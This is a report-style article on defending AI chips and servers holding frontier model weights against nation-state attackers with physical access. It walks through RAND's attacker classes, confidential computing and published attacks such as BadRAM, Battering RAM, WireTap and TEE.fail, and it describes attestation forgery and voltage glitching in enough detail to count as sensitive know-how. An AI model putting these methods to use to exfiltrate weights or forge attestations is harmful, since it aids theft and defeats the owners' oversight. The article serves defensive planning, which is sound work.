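# Defending AI chips and servers against a nation-state with physical access

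## The attacker, the kinds of physical access and the kinds of guarantee

Physical security for AI hardware means protecting the chips and servers that train and run AI models from people who can get near them, open them or take them away. Most computer security deals with attackers who work over a network. Someone who can touch the machine can also tap the wires between two chips, swap a component, or carry the whole server to a laboratory. Makers of bank cards, games consoles and military cipher machines have faced this problem for decades, but it is newer to AI data centres.

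Suppose a single server holds the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Accelerators do most of the server's work. These are chips for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs, with their memory in the same package. A leading state wants what is in the server and can get physical access to it, either for ten minutes through a bribed technician or for years because the building is on its territory. What can the owner of the weights still rely on?

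### An attacker with a billion dollars

The American non-profit research organisation RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They range from OC1, an amateur with a few days and $1,000, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full definition of OC5. Such an operation has about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, takes years, has a budget of up to $1 billion, and uses state infrastructure that took decades to build, including legal cover and the interception of communications. An OC4 operation has 100 people, a year and $10 million. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they mount only a handful at OC5.

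The budget is a poor guide to which attacks such a state can afford. RAND points out that the marginal cost of an attack is far below the cost of developing it, because states reuse their tools. An attack that would require a university to spend half a million dollars on equipment may take an intelligence service some time on a machine it already owns. RAND also reports that many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

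One limit on even a nation-state is the rate at which it can extract data. Every cable, radio leak or power line has a maximum rate, which depends on its bandwidth and noise. In 2024, RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. One terabyte takes about three months to pass through a channel at a million bits per second, and about 250 years at a thousand bits per second. A better antenna or a second leak lets the attacker extract data faster, but only within limits that a defender can calculate.

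The attacker also cannot break a well-tested cipher without its key. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, and a machine that tried 10<sup>20</sup> every second would need more than 10<sup>49</sup> years. There is a little doubt because the OC5 definition includes expertise "years ahead", and no outsider can rule out a secret mathematical advance. The attacker is more likely to bypass the cipher. RAND's list of attacks includes exploiting flawed implementations, using deliberate backdoors and stealing the secret material.

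If a device destroys the only copy of a key, the data encrypted with that key stays unreadable, however much money the attacker has. It is hard to make sure that no other copy exists. RAND lists forgotten, less secure copies among the ways to steal weights, and its strictest set of measures calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", with no alternative way to retrieve a key.

That strictest set belongs to Security Level 5 (SL5), the level at which a system, in RAND's words, "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being. Some of its experts thought that measures against organised crime and insiders would suffice against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever be a serious hurdle to OC5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more hopeful about purpose-built centres that only run finished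 models. It describes them as buildable today with proven technology, provided that connectivity is limited, software is fixed and physical access is restricted. The report still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so this is a judgement about a design, and no site has yet confirmed it. For AI laboratories more broadly, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of requirements, including rules for buildings, with 2028 or 2029 as the target.

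### Where the weights lie in a running server

While the server is off, the weights sit on storage drives, normally encrypted, so a thief who takes a drive without the key cannot read them. To run the model, the main processor (CPU) loads the weights into main memory, which is on modules that plug into the circuit board. The weights then cross a link called PCIe into accelerator memory. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has the chip and 80 gigabytes of memory in a single package, so one terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen H100s. The accelerators exchange intermediate results over other links, called NVLink in NVIDIA's machines. For each piece of text the model produces, the compute cores fetch weights from accelerator memory and multiply them with the user's data.

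A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects much of this route. It is a processor mode that isolates a workload from the machine's operating system and administrators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on servers with Intel CPUs. The CPU encrypts the workload's main memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and its hardware is meant to detect corrupted, replayed or relocated data. Encryption also covers the PCIe link and NVLink connections.

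The owner of the weights may be in another country and needs to know which chip and software will handle them. For this, the chip has a root of trust, the part that holds its first keys and checks the first code it runs. At start-up, the chip records a fingerprint of each layer of software, then signs the record with a key that should never leave the hardware. This produces an attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it is running. The owner checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with the expected ones, and only then releases the key to the weights. An attacker who extracts the signing key can produce the same statement about a machine they control, and the owner will give that machine access to the weights.

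Outside some special cryptographic schemes, compute cores need the actual numbers, so the weights are unencrypted there. Sources disagree about whether they are also unencrypted in accelerator memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor Blackwell control who may read the weights in memory but leave them in plaintext, because encrypting every access would be too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but says that the Blackwell-generation B100 encrypts its memory, though no cloud provider offered the B100 in this mode at the time of writing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* lists accelerator memory among the places where data is "protected", but that could mean access control alone. Thiergart and colleagues treat data in accelerator memory as unencrypted, and a defender who plans for OC5 has good reason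 to do the same.

### Attacks on the board and attacks inside the chip

The tools an attacker needs depend on where the plaintext is. *SoK*, a 2025 review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, separates attacks on the board from attacks inside the chip. In an attack on the board, the attacker adds, removes or replaces components, or taps or changes the wires between them. They can watch and manipulate what enters and leaves a chip without altering the chip itself. In an attack inside the chip, the attacker targets the silicon and metal layers by touching internal wires with microscopic probes, altering them with an ion beam, or hiding an extra circuit in the design before manufacture.

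Board attacks are much cheaper than chip attacks. The features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, and a board has at most thousands of parts, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors. Encryption removes much of this advantage. If the wire carries only encrypted and authenticated data, the attacker cannot read it even with a tiny, well-hidden probe, and has to attack the chip instead.

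That is enough protection for many products. Harrison and colleagues cite Microsoft's Xbox One, whose designers treated every exposed pin on the board as a target but did not worry about attacks inside the chip, because such an attack costs more than several video games. Model weights are worth more to an attacker. Harrison and colleagues concede that chip attacks become realistic when the attacker is a nation-state, and that the defender then needs countermeasures for both the board and the chip. They would still encrypt first, because that leaves the attacker no easy attack.

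Two techniques are hard to classify as attacks on the board or on the chip. A side channel is unintended leakage of information through power use, radiation, timing or sound. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or circuits so that it skips a check or reveals a secret. Harrison and colleagues class both as board attacks because they exploit the behaviour of an intact chip, whose supply voltage is another signal the attacker can watch or change. Both may reduce the cost of an attack by extracting a secret from deep inside a chip without anyone opening it.

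Accelerator memory falls between the two levels. Its connections are outside the main chip but inside the package, where an ordinary board tap can't reach them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, puts opening the package to probe memory or internal links outside the threat model, the list of attacks that the system is supposed to withstand. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models for accelerators exclude physical attacks. Manufacturers therefore offer no guarantee against probing inside the package, where an OC5 attacker has most reason to look.

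### Four positions of access

The most distant attacker stays outside the fence and monitors radio emissions, the power supply or the cables that leave the site. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, gives a textbook example of what such signals can reveal. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, raises one number to the power of another. A fast way to do this is to square for every binary digit of the secret exponent and also multiply where the digit is 1. The two operations draw different amounts of electricity, so a simple, unprotected implementation reveals its key through its power use. Distance makes the attack harder, because the signal fades and other equipment drowns it out. How much a state can do in practice is uncertain, and such side-channel attacks were among those on which RAND's experts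 disagreed most.

An attacker can also alter the hardware before delivery, at the factory, at a supplier or in transit. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. The best-known supply-chain attack, SolarWinds, began in 2019 and used software. Attackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence put a backdoor into a routine update. Some 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for closer attention and went unnoticed for about 14 months. Hardware is harder to reach. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated its supply chain as a difficult target for weak attackers, because attacking it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long operational presence, all of which a state can have.

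A bribed technician, a false contractor or a blackmailed employee can have brief or insider access inside a guarded site. They may have only minutes, but can leave something behind. Nevo mentions a $180 USB cable containing a hidden device that gives a remote attacker control of the computer. He also calculates that if 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98 per cent chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 per cent, assuming they decide independently. This risk explains why RAND's measures put so much emphasis on interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it.

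Finally, the attacker may own the site or seize it. RAND's list of attacks extends to armed break-in and military takeover. Soldiers who storm a data centre find machines with live secrets in them, and the defender has perhaps minutes to destroy them. A state that bought the chips can study them for years in its own laboratories, and can ruin a hundred while learning how to open the next. It may also have signed an agreement about their use and be a covert adversary, one that cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught.

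In the other three positions, the defender controls the building and can use guards, searches and shielding against the intruder. When the attacker controls it, the defender loses those measures or the attacker uses them instead. The defender can then rely only on cryptography, protections built into the chip, and whatever inspection the building's owner will allow.

### What there is to protect, and what a defence can promise

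Weights are the most obvious target. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). No one can recall a stolen copy. The developer can't monitor its use, and, as Nevo points out, the thief can train away the model's refusals.

Cryptographic keys matter because they give access to other things and are small enough to leak quickly. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, about thirty billion times less than a terabyte of weights. At a thousand bits per second, leaking the weights would take 250 years, while leaking the key would take about a quarter of a second. An attacker who already has the encrypted file needs only the key to read it.

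The third asset is the truth of claims about how chips are used, such as the claim that an accelerator is running the approved software or that a hall of chips has not trained a forbidden model. Here the attacker wants to deceive a customer or an inspector, and may have nothing to steal. The last asset is availability, meaning whether the machines work when their owner needs them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that whoever controls the host can deny service at will. Encryption does not stop an attacker from cutting the power.

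Defences differ in the kind of guarantee they give as much as in strength. Prevention means that the attack fails however much the attacker spends, as long as certain assumptions hold. Strong encryption on a wire comes close to prevention if the keys at both ends are safe.

Most physical defences only slow an attack or increase the resources it requires. Requiring more resources does little by itself against OC5. Delay helps more, provided that it allows time for a response, such as the arrival of guards. The strength of a defence also depends on whether the attacker must repeat the work for each device. A class break is one successful attack that defeats every device of a kind, for instance because they all share a key or a design flaw. A year of laboratory work to open one accelerator is a serious obstacle if it exposes only that accelerator's secrets, but it is well worth the effort if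 it exposes the secrets of every accelerator of that kind.

With tamper response, a device erases its secrets as soon as it detects an intrusion. This requires a sensor to detect the intrusion, power to carry out the erasure, and a secret small enough to destroy quickly, which in practice means a key and not the weights themselves. Tamper evidence is a weaker guarantee that an intrusion will leave marks a later inspection can find. That is too late to prevent the theft of weights, but it can deter a state that fears exposure, if someone inspects the device and the findings are acted on.

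The remaining guarantee is a cap on what can be lost. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, set low enough that theft would take impractically long even if every other defence failed and nobody noticed. They state that this assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. RAND's experts had argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them an excellent tool with little effect on normal use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would ruin normal use. A limit on the data link does not stop anyone from walking out with a drive, and it cannot protect something as small as a 32-byte key.

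| Position of the attacker | Weights | Keys | Truth of claims | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening from outside the fence | Hard: leaks are slow and the weights are large | Possible: a key is a few dozen bytes | Safe unless a signing key leaks | Listening alone does no harm |
| Altering hardware before delivery | A hidden circuit can open a way out | A backdoor can copy or weaken keys | A chip can sign false statements from its first day | A hidden switch can disable machines later |
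| Brief or insider access to a guarded site | Copying, stolen drives, devices left behind | Board taps, side channels, fault injection | Swapped parts, doctored sensors | Sabotage |
| Owning or seizing the site | Every attack, including opened chips | Laboratory work, with a class break as the prize | Forged attestations, undeclared use | Under the attacker's control |

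## Memory encryption and remote attestation

Confidential computing is a commercial technology that combines a trusted execution environment (TEE) with attestation, so that a customer can run a workload in an untrusted data centre without the machine's owner being able to read it. Its designers wanted to stop software attacks, for instance by an intruder who has taken over a cloud administrator's account. It is less clear whether it protects against someone who opens the server. Since 2024, several university teams have tried such physical attacks with equipment costing between about $10 and $1,000.

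### From encrypted memory to a released key

A cloud server usually runs several customers' workloads, each in its own virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer). A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines and, on an ordinary server, can read all the data in them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX prevent the hypervisor from reading the data in selected virtual machines. Intel's older SGX does the same for a smaller unit called an enclave, which may hold only part of one program.

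*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version of memory encryption and attestation. A small security processor on the CPU die generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that handles all traffic to main memory. The controller encrypts each block on its way to memory and decrypts it on its way back, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. The cipher is AES, with 256-bit keys on recent processors. For attestation, the security processor signs the fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial software with a key derived from fuses set in the factory. AMD's certificates let a remote customer check that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip before releasing the decryption key for the weights.

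The signature confirms the software's identity but not that the software is safe. Asad and colleagues point out that attestation reports a backdoored image's fingerprint without any warning, so the customer has to know beforehand which fingerprints to accept.

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from swapping two encrypted pages or putting back an old copy of one, because the hypervisor still decides which physical memory backs each address that the customer's software uses. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of who owns each page and checks it at every relevant access. The table tracks addresses but contains no cryptographic check of the data that the memory modules return, so an attacker who can tamper with the modules may get around it.

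### How an accelerator joins

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studies the H100 by instrumenting the only open-source part of NVIDIA's system and piecing together the rest from patents and talks. It labels some of its conclusions as speculation. NVIDIA's protection requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, under TDX or SEV-SNP.

When the accelerator starts, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A driver inside the virtual machine and a control processor on the accelerator then agree on a master key, from which they derive the keys for each channel between them. The virtual machine and the accelerator cannot access each other's private memory, so the sender encrypts data and places it in a staging buffer, a shared area that the host can also read, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it. The accelerator's protected region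 can take up about 90 per cent of its memory. The accelerator also signs an attestation of its own, which software in the virtual machine checks before turning on protected mode.

This last step makes the accelerator's guarantee depend on the CPU's. If an attacker can fake the CPU's attestation, the customer no longer knows whether anyone checked the accelerator, or whether the accelerator that passed the check is the one doing the work.

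Gu and colleagues confirm that the H100 does not encrypt its memory while running and protects it only with access rules. The accelerator therefore has to erase its memory before another customer uses it. Their study does not settle the disagreement about Blackwell. The H100's threat model includes attackers who tap the PCIe link or remove the accelerator from the server. It excludes attacks that involve opening the chip package, on the grounds that they are highly impractical in the real world. That is a fair assumption about most thieves, but not about an OC5 operation.

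### Same data, same address, same ciphertext

Current server CPUs encrypt main memory deterministically. In simplified form, the ciphertext is

*C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *P*)

where *K* is the key, *A* the physical address and *P* the plaintext. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, names this as a major cause of the recent attacks. The address is part of the formula so that the same data looks different in two places. But nothing in the formula changes with time. If a program writes 7, then 3, then 7 again to one address, somebody watching the wire sees ciphertexts X, Y and X, and learns without any key that the first and third values are equal.

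An attacker who also knows some of the plaintext values can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts. This works only where few values are possible. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and a random 16-byte block has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, too many to list. Each dictionary also works for only one address. Copying terabytes of weights this way would be laborious, but the risk extends beyond keys. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext leaks.

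The long-known remedy is for the processor to add a number *N* that changes with every write, so that *C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *N*, *P*) and no ciphertext repeats. To detect tampering, the processor stores a short tag with each block, computed from the contents and a secret key. To detect replay, in which an attacker returns an old block with its old, still valid tag, the processor needs the latest *N* for every block. These numbers are too many to keep on the chip, so they are stored in the same untrusted memory and protected by an integrity tree, in which a second layer of tags protects the numbers, a third layer protects the second, and so on up to a single value inside the processor.

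The tree takes up more space and can take longer to check as memory grows. Suppose each block has 64 bytes, its tag and number take 8 bytes each, and each node of the tree covers eight nodes below it. Tags and numbers then add a quarter to the memory used, before counting the upper layers. The tree has 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. In the worst case, the processor has to go through every level to check one block, although it can keep frequently used nodes on the chip.

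SGX on personal computers guaranteed that memory would return what the processor last wrote there. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that the server version dropped this guarantee to raise encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The choice is understandable for AI, since moving terabytes of weights through 512 megabytes would hardly have been practical. According to Sakurai, Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance.

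### Redirecting memory: BadRAM and Battering RAM

The first pair of attacks exploits the missing check on contents. Each memory module has a small configuration chip that reports the module's size to the server. heise online's *BadRAM* describes this chip as roughly thirty years old in principle and often poorly secured. In BadRAM, the attacker alters the chip so that the processor uses addresses that do not exist, and two addresses lead to the same memory cells. The table of page owners treats the two addresses as separate, so an attacker can leave the protected workload at one and reach its encrypted contents through the other.

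*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) describes an attack that defeats SEV-SNP's attestation for about $10. It requires one-time access to a memory module, which could happen before the server reaches the data centre. The attack uses aliases, which are different addresses that lead to the same memory location. Intel's systems were less exposed because they already checked for aliases. AMD has since added its own check at start-up, and Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report now shows whether the processor completed it.

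A start-up check does not catch memory tampering that begins later. Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that the team built for about $50. It targets servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current one. At start-up the device passes everything through unchanged. Later, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025), flipping a switch makes it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to the team's conference abstract, which cysecstream (2026) reproduces, this bypasses the start-up checks introduced after BadRAM. On Intel machines, the attacker can read and write SGX-protected memory at will. The attack also works against SEV-SNP, and according to SecurityWeek, the researchers believe no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

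### Reading along: WireTap and TEE.fail

In the second pair of attacks, the attacker records the memory traffic and exploits repetitions in it, without altering anything in memory. This idea predates the cheap equipment. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that a listener can learn a good deal from the addresses alone, which the processor sends unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues put the cost of the listening equipment in that work at around $170,000, a price that had allowed sellers of TEE-based services to dismiss the attack as practical only in a laboratory.

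WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, brought the price of attacking DDR4 memory under $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took under 45 minutes. It gave the team an SGX signing key, with which they could forge attestations that Intel's own verification software accepted. They used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its users' data in enclaves, and received the secret value from which the network derives its keys.

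TEE.fail, by mostly the same team as WireTap, extended this to DDR5, the current generation, and to TDX. Chuang and colleagues again spent under $1,000 by buying outdated measuring equipment second-hand. Their interposer can record only one of the server's memory channels, so they modify the operating system's kernel to place the data they want on that channel, and control the victim's execution closely enough to know what they are recording. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, also stresses that the attacker has to compromise the kernel as well as install the device. An attacker who owns the server already has that access, but a bribed technician needs a second intrusion, possibly with help from a colleague over the network. Schneier reports that the attack takes three minutes, while Ritual reports about 15 in its review.

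The attacker recovers the key in a similar way to the RSA key in the earlier power-measurement example. To produce a signature, the processor multiplies a point on a mathematical curve by a secret number. A common shortcut is to calculate a small table of multiples, then look up one entry for each group of digits in the secret. The table has so few entries that the attacker can recognise each one by its ciphertext, and the entries the processor reads reveal the digits. One signing operation was enough to recover an Intel key from a machine with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", which means that its owner had installed every security update.

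AMD had meanwhile given its Zen 5 servers a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues describe the leak as closed on these machines, which is true for software attackers. But an attacker with physical access can still read the encrypted data from the wires outside the chip. Chuang and colleagues did this and recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine, even though the program using the keys, OpenSSL, was written so that its timing would not reveal them.

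### What one stolen key is worth

Every Intel CPU has its own signing key, so stealing one does not reveal the others. But a customer's usual check establishes only that a genuine, updated Intel CPU signed the report, not which CPU it was or where it is. An attacker with one stolen key can therefore make any computer pass the check, even one without a TEE. The review from Ritual mentions a forged TDX report with nonsensical fingerprints that passed as "UpToDate". A customer who accepts every valid signature therefore relies on the security of the worst-guarded CPU of that type in the world. A state can buy a server with such a CPU and open it at home, so the guards at the customer's data centre cannot prevent the theft of a key.

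The attacker still has to get the customer to connect to the false machine. The owner of the site can do this easily, while an outsider has to redirect the connection. If the attacker succeeds, the customer sends the key that decrypts the weights, and perhaps the weights too. A limit on outgoing data does little to prevent this, because the customer believes the transfer is legitimate.

An attacker who breaks the CPU's attestation can also defeat the accelerator's, without attacking an accelerator. Chuang and colleagues took an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, then passed NVIDIA's check while their work ran without any TEE protection. A real accelerator had signed the attestation, but with the CPU's attestation broken, nothing tied it to the machine in use.

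Some applications are designed in ways that increase the loss from one compromised machine. In Secret's network, all the machines share a single master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted another key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network without compromising Intel's signing key. An AI company that gave every server the same key to its weights would be vulnerable to the same kind of class break.

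### What the vendors promise

Intel says its memory encryption does not protect against WireTap and Battering RAM, and notes that it disclosed this limit in 2021. It claims limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, but no integrity or replay protection. Intel did not list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position and lists the affected processors as the fourth and fifth generations of the Xeon server line and the newer Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures because AMD, like Intel, considers physical attacks out of scope.

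Asad and colleagues explain that the company running the hypervisor is usually also the one that houses the machine. TEEs are designed so that customers don't have to trust the company as hypervisor operator, but they must still trust it to keep the machine physically secure. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, since the provider has guards and a reputation to lose, and a stolen administrator's password is a more likely problem than a technician with an interposer. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs precisely so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is, although the vendors never promised that this would be safe.

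Intel's newer fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offer a mode with cryptographic integrity tags, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks that use memory aliases. The tags make redirection attacks like Battering RAM harder, but they don't stop TEE.fail, because they detect changes to data and TEE.fail makes none. Asad and colleagues, writing in June 2026, describe SEV-SNP's exclusion of physical attacks as architectural and do not expect a later version to change it.

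NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, extends confidential computing to the whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus, including all the NVLink connections, which should defeat simple taps between accelerators. The article presents this as a defence against nation-states but gives no threat model. It is also unclear whether "every bus" means that the memory inside each package is encrypted, or whether the CPUs' main memory resists replay. Until NVIDIA publicly claims these protections and somebody tests them, a defender should assume that the older exclusion of attacks on opened packages still applies.

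### Repairing the encryption

Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change the encryption engine in existing CPUs. A fix therefore requires new chips that can add freshness values and integrity trees to a terabyte of memory without slowing it down too much. The researchers treat this as an open problem. De Meulemeester's slides describe strong cryptography for memory as "abandoned by Intel, AMD, and Arm". Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic in 2026.

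*SecDDR* (2022) proposes putting part of the protection in the memory modules. The manufacturer gives each module a key and a certificate. The processor checks the certificate at start-up, and the processor and module then authenticate the traffic between them. Data that an interposer redirected or replayed would fail authentication. The customer must also trust the memory manufacturer, because a state that obtains the manufacturer's keys could produce modules that pass the certificate check. Like today's servers, the design leaves the type and flow of commands visible. Fresh encryption of the data alone would not hide them either, so the leak that Lee and colleagues exploited in 2020 needs a separate remedy.

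The other principled solution De Meulemeester names is to build the memory and processor so closely together that there is no convenient wire to tap. He notes that this is inflexible and limits the amount of memory. Accelerators already have this kind of memory, and it keeps out the $50 attacks. But the barrier is then mechanical instead of cryptographic, and nobody has published a price for getting through an accelerator's package that a defender could compare with the cost of an interposer.

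### Proving where a machine stands

The alternative to changing the encryption is to accept attestations only from CPUs in places the customer trusts. The simplest way to do this is to keep a list of known CPUs. Intel's attestations identify the CPU, so the customer can reject any from a CPU that is not on the list. An attestation signed with a key from a server in the attacker's laboratory would then be rejected, because Intel's certificate ties that key to an unlisted CPU.

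In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the machines vouches for the entries on the list. It reads each CPU's identifier from evidence signed by the chip's vendor, then issues a certificate for that identifier with its own key. The customer performs the usual attestation and checks that the CPU's identifier matches the one in the certificate. This extra step took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. TEE Anchor covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs, though the Arm version was tested in emulation because no production hardware existed. Intel has a similar scheme for its own CPUs, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Ritual complained in its review that the scheme's tools had not yet shipped, but by September 2026 Sakurai described it as part of Intel's attestation software.

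*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) goes further and assumes that the host's software may be hostile. Its scheme links the CPU's attestation to a second one from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records what the machine loaded at start-up and that the cloud provider has certified. The two sets of measurements have to match, so a false operator cannot combine a report from one machine with a certificate from another. The check takes longer, around 300 to 550 milliseconds by the figures Sakurai quotes, and it relies on another component that may have its own flaws.

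The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate effort with the same name, aims to remove the need for the provider's signature. Its members confirm in person that a specific CPU is in a specific data centre, then add it to a shared register if a majority votes in favour. According to Ritual's review, only this basic level with human witnesses was working, and the cryptographic and continuous checks were still only planned. Visiting every CPU does not scale to a large cloud, but it might suit a smaller number of high-value AI servers that the defender wants a person to inspect anyway.

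With all of these schemes, trusting a chip requires trusting the building it is in. Rezabek and colleagues trust the cloud provider because it would lose more from the damage to its reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That argument is weak where a government gives the provider orders. Sakurai excludes hardware altered before delivery and attackers who can physically reach the listed machines. Both exclusions matter when the attacker is a state. An insider who extracts the key of one listed CPU, which is only a few dozen bytes, can use it elsewhere to forge a report showing an identifier that the customer trusts. TEE Anchor lets the organisation withdraw a certificate at once, and security updates replace the signing keys, but the organisation can respond to a theft only if it notices it.

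### What memory encryption is worth against a state

In a building the defender controls, memory encryption still blocks the easy attacks. Someone who steals a memory module, or cools it to preserve its contents while moving it to another machine, gets only ciphertext. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor from abroad cannot read the weights directly from main memory. The remaining attacks require putting a device into a running server and, for TEE.fail, controlling its kernel as well. OC5 has far more resources than it needs to do both, so the defender has to prevent it from getting the few minutes of physical access needed to install the device.

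Such a visit may leave no mark on the server, so detection depends on cameras, searches, and colleagues who talk. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard. Ritual's review still calls interposers a "loud" method, because several people have to get the equipment past the guards, install it and retrieve the data. A data centre that opens its servers for maintenance without a second person present loses most of its chance of detecting the visit.

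An attacker who owns the building can defeat main-memory encryption at little cost. The defender should assume that the attacker can read any key that passes through main memory, and should not treat an attestation from an Intel or AMD server as sufficient reason to send weights to such a site. The remaining obstacles are inside the CPU and accelerator packages, and the attacker needs a laboratory to overcome them.

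A state may also have legal power over the companies involved, in which case it doesn't need an interposer. The review from Ritual cites secret orders that forbid a cloud provider to tell its customers. A provider under such an order controls the firmware and the network around the protected machine. According to the review, Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the CPUs they ship, though this is admittedly speculation. Sakurai's description of the vendor as knowing either the attestation key or the secret from which it is derived partly supports this. A government that obtained this material could forge attestations without opening a server.

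Spreading the work over several countries makes false results easier to detect but the weights harder to keep secret. When four operators in different countries run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But if all four hold the weights, a state can get a copy by compelling any one of them.

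## Keys stored inside the chip

A server CPU or accelerator leaves the factory with a secret of a few dozen bytes in its silicon. The chip derives its attestation key from this secret, and the root of trust that holds the secret also handles the memory encryption keys. An attacker who controls the root of trust can therefore forge attestations and decrypt protected memory without tapping the memory bus.

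### How a chip gets its secret

The simplest store is read-only memory, whose bits the manufacturer fixes in the chip's layout. All chips of one design therefore have the same contents, which suits the first code a chip runs and the fingerprints of public keys, but not a secret that should differ from chip to chip. The contents are also easy to read. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) mentions that enthusiasts who preserve old video games read such memories at scale with microscopes and open-source software.

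Fuses let the manufacturer write a different value into each finished chip. In a metal fuse, a strong current melts a tiny wire, and anyone who removes the layers above it can see the gap under an electron microscope. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage punctures it to create a conducting path. The insulator can be as thin as a nanometre, so thin that a scanning electron microscope can't show the hole. Sellers of antifuse memory therefore claimed that its contents were virtually impossible to detect.

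A chip can also derive its key from manufacturing variation. Tiny differences between transistors push each cell of SRAM, the usual on-chip memory, towards 0 or 1 when it powers up. Most cells settle on the same value each time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. The chip can rebuild a key from this pattern at every start, using some stored data to correct the unsteady cells, so opening a chip that is switched off reveals no key. While the chip is running, however, the key is in ordinary circuits, where an attack can reach it. Some high-security devices keep the key in battery-backed memory instead, so that they can erase it when someone opens them.

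Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out how AMD's Zen 3 server CPUs turn a fused secret into a signing key. In simplified form, the key comes from

*S<sub>v</sub>* = *H*<sup>255−*v*</sup>(*S*)

where *S* is the fused secret, *v* the firmware version (from 0 to 255) and *H* a one-way function that the processor applies 255 − *v* times. A CPU running version 10 can calculate the value for version 9 by applying *H* once more, but it cannot work backwards to version 11. If a flaw in version 10 leaks the key, AMD can issue version 11 and customers can refuse anything older.

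### Voltage glitching

When an AMD CPU starts, its security processor loads a public key from a memory chip on the board and compares the key's fingerprint with a value in its read-only memory. If the two match, it accepts firmware signed with that key. Buhren and Krachenfels defeated this check with about $42 of equipment. They put their own key on the board, then sent false commands to the voltage regulator to lower the supply voltage for an instant during the comparison.

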